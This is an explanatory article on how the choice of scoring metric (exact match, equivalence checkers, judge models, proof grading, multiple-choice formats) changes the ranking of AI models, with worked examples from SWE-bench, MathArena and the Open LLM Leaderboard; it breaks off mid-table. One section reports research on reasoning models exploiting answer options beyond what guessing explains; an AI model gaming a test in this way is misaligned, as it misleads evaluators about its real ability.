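# How strict and lenient scoring metrics change the ranking of AI models

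## How model outputs become a score and a ranking

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and marking rules that researchers use to compare AI models. A task can be an exam question with one right answer, a bug to fix in a software project or a passage to translate. Each model works through the tasks, an evaluator turns its outputs into a score, and a leaderboard lists the models from highest to lowest score.

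In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues say a benchmark consists of the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches its key, and the procedure that combines the marks on single questions into a summary number. An evaluator can change the matching rule or the summary procedure and rescore the same outputs without running any model again. This changes the scores and sometimes the ranking of the models.

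### The steps from output to ranking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, write the evaluation of a model m on a benchmark Q as three nested functions:

EVALUATE(m, Q) = AGGREGATE of SCORE(m, q) over all tasks q in SELECT(Q)

SELECT determines which tasks count, SCORE assigns a number to the model's output for each task, and AGGREGATE combines those numbers into one. Ordinary accuracy is the simplest case. It uses every task, scores each output 1 or 0, and takes the mean.

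The choice of aggregate affects the ranking even when the scoring of single answers stays the same. Hofmann and colleagues followed six language models through their training and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten random tasks per benchmark, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average when they used plain accuracy. The error fell to 14.1 places when they replaced the mean with an estimate that accounts for how hard each task is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With 500 tasks, the errors were much closer, at 9.1 places for accuracy and 8.4 for the estimate.

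Most leaderboards need more steps than this. Models often answer differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat tasks, and many leaderboards cover several benchmarks. The full sequence is to select the tasks, score each attempt (one run of a model on one task), combine the attempt scores for each task, combine the task scores into a benchmark score, combine the benchmark scores into a composite index, and rank the models by that index.

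Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a separate part for most of these steps. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a scorer marks each attempt, and a "reducer" merges repeated attempts at a task into one value. The user can choose the mean, the most common score, the maximum, or one of several rules that require a minimum number of successes. A metric such as accuracy then summarises the results across tasks. By default, the software uses the first metric of the first score on the list as the evaluation's headline number. The default reducer is the mean, so two teams with identical outputs can publish different numbers if one of them changes that setting.

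### Strict and lenient metrics

Metric A is stricter than metric B, and B is more lenient than A, if A never gives more credit than B on the same outputs and sometimes gives less. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of AI agents that turn questions into database queries, the official scorer was stricter than the study's own scorer. It rejected 19 answers that the study's scorer accepted, and accepted none that the study's scorer rejected.

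Strictness can enter at every step of the chain:

| Step | A lenient choice | A stricter choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Select tasks | Leave out tasks the model did not answer | Keep them and count them as zero |
| Score each attempt | Accept "19,000 crore" where the key has "Rs. 19,000 crore" | Accept only the exact wording of the key |
| Combine attempts | Keep the best attempt | Give credit only if every attempt succeeds |
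| Combine tasks | Average the partial credit | Count only tasks with full credit |
| Combine benchmarks | Average the benchmark scores | Take the lowest benchmark score |
| Sort | Sort by the more generous of two recorded numbers | Sort by the less generous one |

Inspect uses the strict option in the first row. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, empty responses and answers in the wrong format score 0 by default and stay in the denominator.

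Making a benchmark harder differs from making its metric stricter. Removing the easy tasks usually lowers scores, but it can raise the score of a model that does well on the hard ones. Some pairs of metrics also can't be ranked by strictness. On a task with five attempts, three successes give 0.6 under the mean and 1 under the most common score, while two successes give 0.4 and 0, so neither metric is stricter than the other.

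Real scorers can be incomparable in the same way. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored twelve models' answers to 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, once by string matching and once with a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer is right. The judge's scores ranged from 87.19% to 94.83%, and the string matcher's from 75.12% to 89.66%. The judge must still have rejected some answers that the string matcher accepted, because scores rose further, to between 94.1% and 98.0%, under a rule that gave credit when either method did. The either-or rule is therefore more lenient than string matching in the sense defined here, but the judge is not.

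### When a new metric can change the order

If each model's new score depends only on its old score, and a higher old score always gives a higher new one, the ranking cannot change. For example, the order stays the same if we multiply every model's final score by ten, subtract ten points from it, or square it (provided no scores are negative). Rounding the final scores can create ties, but it cannot reverse the order of two models.

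This holds for the score of the whole model but not for a rule applied to single tasks, as a small made-up example shows. Two models each attempt four tasks. Each task has four criteria, which are requirements that the output either meets or does not. The lenient rule averages the share of criteria met across tasks. The strict rule, all-pass, gives credit for a task only if the output meets every criterion.

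| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Lenient score | Strict score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 81% | 25% |
| Model B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 75% |

Model A scores higher than model B under the lenient rule but far lower under the strict one. A meets more criteria in total, 13 against 12, but its three misses fall on three different tasks, while all four of B's misses fall on one. Squaring each task's score before averaging also puts B ahead, 0.75 to 0.67. Squaring the two final lenient scores instead leaves A ahead, 0.66 to 0.56.

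A change of metric can reorder models for two reasons. One is that the models spread their successes differently over tasks, criteria or attempts, as A and B do. For example, a model that always solves the same half of the tasks has the same average as a model that solves every task half of the time. The second model ranks higher under pass@k, which requires one success in k attempts, while the first ranks higher under pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed.

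The choice of metric can have a large effect on a real leaderboard. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) calculates where a hypothetical model would rank on TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, if it came first on more than half of the datasets. The model would miss the top ten under four of the leaderboard's five main metrics, because those metrics favour models that rarely do badly over models that are sometimes the best.

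The other reason is that the rule treats the models' outputs unequally. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* notes that a lenient scorer that helps every model by the same amount raises their scores without changing the differences between them. In its results, however, leniency on the hard tasks added 5.7 percentage points to one version of the agent and 3.0 to another.

In Pall's data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranked last of the twelve models under string matching but tied for first under the either-or rule, because the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that string matching had marked wrong. Across the models, Pall found that response length did not predict which rejected answers the judge would accept, after controlling for task type and model. The cause is still unknown, though the models also ran under different limits on output length, which may account for some of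 the difference.

Coding benchmarks show the same mechanism without any judge. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs, and an AI agent gets credit for a bug if its fix, or patch, passes the project's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the passing patches from the 30 best agents against tougher tests, and about one in five failed. Agents lost 14.56 points on average, but the losses were uneven enough to change the order of the leaderboard. The leader, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth, while the runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, lost 12.0 and took first place. Tougher tests can also wrongly reject a good fix because it differs from the reference solution. Yu and colleagues found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks and repaired the tests before computing these figures.

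Neither reason guarantees that the ranking will change. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports the share of translations that score at least 80 points on a quality scale, which ignores how far each score is from 80. It also ranks the models by their average score on that scale, and the ranking stays stable.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

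Researchers usually measure how much a ranking has changed with a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orderings give values around 0. There are two common versions.

Spearman's rho starts from d, the difference between a model's rank in one list and its rank in the other. For n models without ties,

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1))

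Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models. Call a pair concordant if both lists have the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Then

tau = (concordant pairs - discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau is easier to interpret than rho. As *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, (1 - tau)/2 is the proportion of pairs in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten has swapped. Rho squares the rank differences, so one model that moves four places adds 16 to the sum, while four models that each move one place add only 4 in total.

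The five agents that led SWE-bench Verified before the re-scoring by Yu and colleagues make a convenient worked example. The ranks here are among these five only. (The third and fourth had equal original scores, and the table keeps the order in which the leaderboard had them.)

| Agent | Original score | Rank | Score with tougher tests | Rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAE | 78.8 | 1 | 62.2 | 3 | 4 |
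| live-SWE-agent | 77.4 | 2 | 65.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 3 | 61.2 | 5 | 4 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8 | 4 | 63.8 | 2 | 4 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 5 | 61.8 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so rho = 1 - (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.30. Of the ten possible pairs, four have swapped: TRAE with live-SWE-agent, TRAE with EPAM, Rovo Dev with EPAM, and Rovo Dev with ACoder. Tau is therefore (6 - 4)/10 = 0.20. With only five models, one more swapped pair would have brought tau down to zero. Rho and tau differ here even though they describe the same pair of rankings, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

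Over all 30 agents, the same re-scoring gives a rho of 0.82, so the ranking as a whole mostly held. But the order of the top five changed a lot, which the overall figure doesn't show.

Thirty models form 435 pairs, and swapping first and second place reverses only one of them, so tau drops from 1 to 0.995 and rho to 0.9996. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, report that researchers who compare search engines often treat two rankings as effectively equivalent once tau reaches 0.9. With 30 models, the leader could fall to 22nd place while the other models kept their order, and tau would still be just above 0.9.

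Yilmaz and colleagues also compared two real rankings of the search systems in TREC 8, an evaluation campaign for search engines. One ranking used the full relevance judgments, and the other used a shortcut that needed far fewer. Tau was 0.733 overall, 0.955 among the ten worst systems and -0.378 among the ten best, so the shortcut put the best systems closer to reverse order than to the correct order.

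One remedy is a coefficient that gives more weight to the top of the list. Yilmaz and colleagues proposed AP correlation, which compares each item only with the items ranked above it. In their example, eight systems have a true order of 1 to 8. One method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Both rankings have five swapped pairs and so the same tau, 0.64, although only the second puts the best system first. AP correlation is about 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

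A weighted version of Kendall's tau serves the same purpose. The main experiments in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) weight each model by one over the square of its rank, so an error about first place counts far more than one further down. The weights can be cut off after the third model, or after the first if the reader only wants to know which model is best.

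## Deciding whether a short answer is correct

Many benchmark tasks have a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a name, and the answer key gives one way of writing it. The scorer must decide whether the model's answer means the same thing. The usual metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the two answers are equal under some comparison rule. Despite the name, that rule can range from comparing characters to asking another language model whether the answers match.

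### Five comparison rules

Suppose the answer key has 1/2. The table shows which responses each rule accepts, starting with the strictest.

| Rule | 1/2 | 1/2. (with a full stop) | 0.5 | one half | 0.499 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical strings | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Normalised strings | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Symbolic or numeric equivalence | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
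| Equivalence within 1% | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Judge model | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on its instructions |

Comparing two strings character by character takes almost no computation, and anyone can check the result by looking at the strings. If the answer key is right, this method never accepts a wrong answer. But it rejects many correct ones, because a single extra full stop makes the strings differ.

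Normalisation tidies both strings before comparing them, for example by deleting spaces and final full stops and putting everything in lower case. This takes just as little compute, but someone has to choose what to delete. If the correct answer is 1/2, a normaliser that strips all punctuation turns it into 12, so it would accept 12 and still reject 0.5.

An equivalence checker converts both answers into mathematical expressions with a program such as SymPy (a Python library for algebra) and tests whether their difference is zero. If the correct answer is 1/2, the checker accepts 0.5 and 2/4 but rejects "one half" unless a programmer has added code for number words. Running the checker takes little compute, but writing and maintaining it takes a lot of human time, because each new kind of answer (a matrix, an interval, a set) needs its own code.

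A tolerance band accepts any number close enough to the reference. With a 1% band, the condition is

|answer - reference| ≤ 0.01 × |reference|

so a reference of 1/2 lets in everything from 0.495 to 0.505. This makes sense for a measured quantity or a rounded result. It makes much less sense for a count: if exactly 2,000 objects satisfy some condition, the same band accepts 1,981. Somebody who knows the subject has to set the width, probably question by question.

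A judge model compares the response with the reference answer and decides whether they match. This takes one model call per answer, and people have to read a sample of the verdicts to find out how often the judge errs. A judge usually accepts more answers than the other methods, but Pall's scores on the Indian regulation questions were an exception.

### Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

The scorer first has to find the answer in the response, just as it has to find the letter of the chosen option in a multiple-choice test. A strict rule for finding the answer penalises a model for its format even if its mathematics is right.

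This happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ranked openly available models. One of its six benchmarks was MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult school and university problems. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old scorer required a model to end with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is" and finished "I hope it is correct". The scorer extracted the part in between, parsed it with SymPy and compared it with the answer key.

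The scorer could fail at each of these steps. Many models put the answer in a box, the usual convention in LaTeX, and the scorer did not find it. It could not parse intervals, matrices or "100%", and it read the equation 2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0 as the number 0. When comparing answers, it treated 1/3 as different from 0.333333 and k = 1 as different from 1.

Hugging Face replaced this scorer with its own checker, Math-Verify, and re-scored all 3,751 submitted models. Math-Verify marked an average of 61 more problems correct per model, which raised the average score by 4.66 percentage points. Scores rose most on algebra problems, by 8.27 points, probably because their answers are often sets or matrices. A few models gained almost 90 points on the algebra subsets.

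The gains varied between models. The Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and those of the DeepSeek models, which typically box their answers, almost tripled. The mix of models in the top 20 on MATH-Hard changed completely. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, and almost all the models directly below them were Qwen derivatives. The top four on the overall leaderboard did not change, but some lower-ranked models climbed 200 places or more.

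There had been a similar correction before. In July 2024 a forum user, invalid-access, asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* why Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a strong model at the time, had scored only 2.72 out of 100 on these problems. Another user, MaziyarPanahi, later reported in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* seeing the same model listed at 0.31, or 31 out of 100. A member of the leaderboard team replied that they had corrected the parsing and recomputed the scores from the same outputs.

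The metric kept the same name throughout. Hugging Face's documentation page *Scores Normalization* lists MATH as using exact match accuracy. Readers could not tell from that name alone whether a score came from comparing strings, from SymPy or from Math-Verify.

The new rule seems clearly better for comparing mathematical ability. The old score might matter to a company whose software can read only one output format, but the leaderboard already had a separate benchmark for following instructions, IFEval, so the old MATH-Hard score partly counted that skill twice. The post does not give the number of wrong answers that Math-Verify accepts, though, and some of Math-Verify's rules are generous. For example, a question that asks for an exact value arguably shouldn't give credit for 0.333333.

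### Judge models as equality checkers

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests models on new mathematics problems, switched from a parser to a judge model in August 2026. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier procedure, which shows how much work a good parser takes. The team wrote its own parser on top of SymPy and also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each answer. When the two disagreed, a person read the response. The team also built a viewer that flagged suspiciously short outputs, parser errors, and responses where the parser missed a correct answer in the reasoning. Each competition has only 30 or 40 problems, so a few parser errors could distort a model's score.

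*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in a box, however detailed the instructions were. The team added a follow-up message that asks a model to restate a badly formatted answer, and then used it for every model.

The parser and the judge disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers, but the parser needed more and more manual repair as the problems got harder, so the team dropped it. They tested the new judge on all earlier editions of ArXivMath, a benchmark of final-answer questions from recent research papers, and it agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of responses. In the latest three editions, the five models that Dekoninck and colleagues tabulate are at least 3.2 percentage points apart, so a 0.35% error rate would not reorder them if the errors were spread evenly across models.

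Grading errors might not be spread evenly across models, and a high overall agreement rate between judges doesn't show whether they are. In BrokenArXiv, another MathArena benchmark, the judge classifies how a model responds to a request to prove a false statement. Dekoninck and colleagues had three other judge models regrade the saved responses from eleven models. Each agreed with the original judge at least 96.9% of the time, and ten of the eleven models' scores moved by at most 2.3 points. But Muse Spark Open gained between 5.0 and 7.5 points, because some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete and the judges read them differently.

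The wording of the judge's prompt also has a small effect on the ranking. *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, rephrased the prompt while keeping the task and the criteria the same. The old and new rankings agreed closely, with an average Spearman's rho of 0.95 and an average Kendall's tau of 0.87, but a tau of 0.87 still means that roughly one pair of models in fifteen changes order.

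Language-model judges are now common for this job. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index of model intelligence that includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the scorer for these questions as an "Equality Checker LLM". For a separate data-analysis test, the company combines two rules from the table above. A numeric check runs first and can override the judge. This seems sensible, since a program can compare 0.5 with 1/2 more reliably than a language model can, while the judge handles "one half".

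### Near misses on a scale of labels

When a task asks for a label from an ordered scale, a scorer can also give credit for a label close to the correct one. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the ranking of models. Four models read 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies and labelled the company's reply in each on a five-step scale from strong refusal (-2) through a neutral or hedged answer (0) to strong commitment (+2). Each model labelled every exchange under five versions of the instructions and three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

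The same labels were scored with five metrics. Exact accuracy is the share of labels that equal the reference. Within-one accuracy also accepts a label one step away. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, with each label weighted equally. A label's F1 score combines the share of its true cases that the model found with the share of the model's claimed cases that were right. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and penalises large misses more than small ones. Worst-class accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any one label.

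With the standard instructions and a temperature of zero, three of the metrics gave these results:

| Model | Exact accuracy | Macro-F1 | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.617 | 0.511 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.561 | 0.389 | 0.358 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.553 | 0.372 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.542 | 0.361 | 0.340 |

Exact accuracy and macro-F1 rank the models in the same order. Weighted kappa swaps the last two, whose kappa scores differ by 0.001. Chang and colleagues used three methods to merge the rankings from all the instructions, temperatures and these three metrics, and each method produced the same order as exact accuracy.

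The models rank differently under the other two metrics. Under within-one accuracy, Qwen moves from last place to second with two of the merging methods and to third with the other. Under worst-class accuracy, Gemini comes first and Claude falls to second, third or last, depending on the merging method.

Neither of those rankings is very reliable. Of the 253 reference labels, 139 are weak commitment (+1), and another 101 are one step away from it. A program that always answered "weak commitment" would be within one step on 240 of 253 exchanges, or 95%, so models can hardly differ on this metric. (Chang and colleagues give 91%, which doesn't fit their own label counts, but the conclusion is the same.) Worst-class accuracy can instead vary too much, because only two exchanges have the label strong refusal and a model's score on that label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

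Before ranking the models, Chang and colleagues set a rule and used it to exclude both metrics. Macro-F1 met the rule, although it gives those two exchanges a fifth of the total weight. Its confidence interval for Claude runs from 0.354 to 0.639, more than twice as wide as the one for exact accuracy.

The sample is also too small to support most of the ordering. On exact accuracy, no difference between two models remains significant after correction for the six comparisons, so some of the movement among the lower three is noise. Changing the instructions given to the models affected the ranking more than changing the metric, reversing 47% of model pairs on average, compared with 19% for a switch between the three metrics that passed. Chang and colleagues did not calculate uncertainty for either figure.

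When the reference is a whole passage of text, scorers usually give partial credit for similarity. *RankShift* (2026) compared three such metrics on models that convert page images into text. Edit distance counts the character edits needed to turn the output into the reference, while BLEU and METEOR reward shared words and phrases. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a tau between 0.70 and 0.87, but the top model changed. dots.ocr ranked first under edit distance, while Youtu-Parsing ranked fourth under edit distance and first under BLEU and METEOR.

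### Exact match and "emergent" abilities

The best-known argument about exact match concerns progress over time, not leaderboards. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On many tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply.

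Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric often creates the jump. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all of them to be right, so the chance of credit is

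p × p × ... × p = p^L

As models grow, p can rise smoothly while p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly:

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

If a researcher tests the 0.50 model on 200 questions with ten-token answers, it will probably get none of them right, and the ability will look absent. Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with a metric that counts how many tokens are wrong, and the sudden jumps turned into gradual improvement. They also report that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade. Stanford HAI, the university's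 AI research institute, adds that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence.

If every answer has the same length and each model has a single p for all questions, exact match ranks models in the same order as per-token accuracy, because p^L always rises with p. But real models are better at some questions than others, so exact match can change the order. Suppose answers are ten tokens long and model A has p = 0.90 on every question, while model B has p = 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.79 on the rest. B's average per-token accuracy is slightly lower, at 0.89, but under exact match B scores 50% and A scores 35%. The four-task example earlier works the same way, with criteria in place of tokens.

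Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help test whether the model can add. I think both sides can be right, because the strict score describes what a user gets and the smooth score is better for predicting what the next model will do.

 This is a disagreement about purpose, and it leaves open whether the jumps would vanish under every smooth metric.

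Later studies found that some sudden improvements remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two multiple-choice exams, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous metrics: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Under all three metrics, the models did better than random guessing only once their training loss fell below a certain point, although the Brier score began to improve earlier.

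*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) built a continuous counterpart to exact match by averaging the loss on each answer's worst token over the dataset. It uses the worst token because one bad token makes exact match fail. On an addition task, training runs that differed only in their random starting point still fell into two separate groups under this metric, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, so a hard threshold in the metric can't explain the split.

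The field has mostly settled on a middle position. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and inside the models during training. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

### Final answers and proofs

A model can reach the correct final answer to a math problem by guessing or through a faulty argument. Grading the whole proof is stricter in that respect, and MathArena's results show that doing so can change which models look best.

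In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues tested models on four competitions with numerical answers, 130 problems in all. They also had human experts grade proofs for the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Three models appear in both tables:

| Model | Final answers | IMO 2025 proofs (out of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 13.3 |

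Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places on the proof problems. Many of Grok 4's first responses to these problems were extremely short, often giving an answer with no explanation. But the comparison has weaknesses, because the two sets of problems were different, there were only six proof problems, and each model chose its best proof from 32 attempts. Balunovic and colleagues advise caution when comparing models with similar proof scores.

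The newer results cover more models. Dekoninck and colleagues report scores for seven models on MathArena's retired final-answer competitions and on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO):

| Model | Final answers | Rank | USAMO 2026 proofs | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 1 | 98.2% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 2 | 74.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 3 | 95.2% | 2 |
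| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 4 | 47.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 5 | 60.7% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 6 | 51.2% | 5 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 7 | 44.6% | 7 |

Three of the 21 pairs of models swap order, which gives a tau of 0.71. First and last place stay the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 drops two places. The gap between the best and worst models is 54 points on proofs, compared with 26 on final answers.

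Proofs take far more work to grade than short answers. For the 2025 olympiad, two experts marked every solution against the team's own scheme. For USAMO 2026, a jury of three models marked the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. The jury used the lowest of its three marks because, in the team's experience, judge models give marks that are too high. Human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, and so did GPT-5.4 as a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. All of these judges ranked the three models for which the paper lists separate marks in the same order as the human graders, but the gaps were smaller with the lenient judges.

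Human graders also have to decide how much a small gap in a proof matters. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test in which experts met at Harvard for two days to mark AI-written proofs. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, and some proofs were borderline. Checking individual steps takes longer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues, in *Hard2Verify*, needed more than 500 hours of human work to build a benchmark of proofs with every step marked.

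Formal proofs avoid these judgments. The model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so the grading is automatic and strict. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original theorem. MathArena updates its Lean benchmark only every three months because translating theorems into Lean is expensive.

On the September 2026 editions, the three leading models ranked in opposite orders on final answers and Lean proofs. GPT-6.1 Sol led on final answers with 91.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 87.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 82.1%. On the Lean proofs, Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% (25 of 53 problems), Gemini 4 Argon 39.6% (21) and Sol 35.8% (19). The six-problem gap between first and third is not large, and the two benchmarks use different questions. Lean also requires a model to program well, and Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that this gives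 Opus 5.5 its advantage.

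## Choosing between multiple-choice and free-response questions

An evaluator can avoid most of the trouble of matching free answers by listing the possible answers and asking the model to pick one. The answer key is then a letter, and the scorer only has to find out which letter the model chose. The drawback is that a model can get credit for a question it could not have answered without the list. It can guess, rule out options that are clearly wrong, or notice that the right option looks different from the others. Multiple choice is therefore the more lenient format. (The models' outputs also change with the format, so this is a looser sense of "lenient" than the one defined earlier for a fixed set of outputs.)

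### What guessing does to the scores

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. It gets all of the known questions right and one in m of the others, so

accuracy = s + (1 - s)/m

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 60% + 40%/4 = 70% on average, and one that knows 50% scores 62.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, because guessing multiplies every difference by 1 - 1/m, where m is the number of options. With ten options, the scores would be 64% and 55%, a gap of 9 points.

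The order holds, since accuracy always rises with s. An evaluator can also undo the guessing by rearranging the formula:

s = (m × accuracy - 1)/(m - 1)

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 70% on a four-option test to 60%, but it uses the same formula for every model, so the ranking doesn't change. Some tests instead deduct marks for wrong answers, which can make it better for a model to abstain than to guess.

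The smaller gap matters on a short test because an evaluator needs about 60% more four-option questions than free-response ones to tell the two models in the example apart with the same confidence.

### Unequal skill with the options

The formula assumes blind guessing. If the weaker model, which knows 50% of the answers, can rule out two wrong options on the rest, it scores 50% + 50%/2 = 75% and overtakes the stronger model, which still guesses blindly and scores 70%.

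The answer options alone can help a model identify the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. This shows that correct and incorrect options differ in detectable ways, but not that an ordinary model uses those differences. Without the special training, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

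*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured how much 27 models gain from seeing the answer options. It compared each model's accuracy with options to the accuracy that the guessing formula predicts from its free-response score. Nearly every model gained more than guessing could explain. Before correction for guessing, all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than on free-response questions. Some of that gap may come from grading, because the program that checked the free responses may have rejected correct answers.

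The gains were larger for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. When models saw only the answer options and not the question, reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than the others. Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each question with "no other option is correct", which was sometimes the right answer, and the advantage fell to 5.3 points.

Unequal gains don't always reorder models. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models on twelve benchmarks before and after removing the questions that a detection tool flagged as having shortcuts. The ranking stayed the same, but removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places.

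### Unequal extraction failures

The formula also assumes that the scorer can identify the chosen letter in every response. If the scorer can't find a letter in 12% of the stronger model's responses, that model's score drops from 70% to 61.6%, just below the weaker model's 62.5%.

Parsing failure rates can differ between models by far more than 12 points. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parsing rule failed on 1.3% of the MMLU-Pro responses from Falcon-3 7B, 16.1% from Llama-3 8B and 47.4% from Llama-3 3B. In *ABCD* (2026), the main parsing rule worked on more than 95% of responses from most models but only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

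These failures have reversed the order of two models. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when a parsing rule extracted the answers, but lost when a language model or a person extracted them.

The usual remedy is a more lenient scoring rule. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, first gave credit only for a letter inside an answer tag. After a review of model responses, it added a scorer that also accepts a bare letter or a phrase such as "answer is A". Responses that match none of these patterns score zero. *ABCD* is more lenient and picks a random option for them.

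The effect of a better answer parser depends on the models and the data. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) replaced a scorer that took the first letter it found, which changed Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy by 26 points and the models' accuracy by 5 points on average. But in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), better answer extraction on Korean questions barely changed the model ranking (Spearman's rho = 0.99).

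### Reading the choice from probabilities

A scorer doesn't have to wait for the model to write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the scorer can compare the probabilities of the options directly. There are four common methods:

| Method | What the model sees | What the scorer compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter scoring | The question and all options | The probabilities of A, B, C and D |
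| Text scoring (also called cloze) | The question without the list of options | The probability of each option's text |
| Hybrid scoring | The question and all options | The probability of each option's text |
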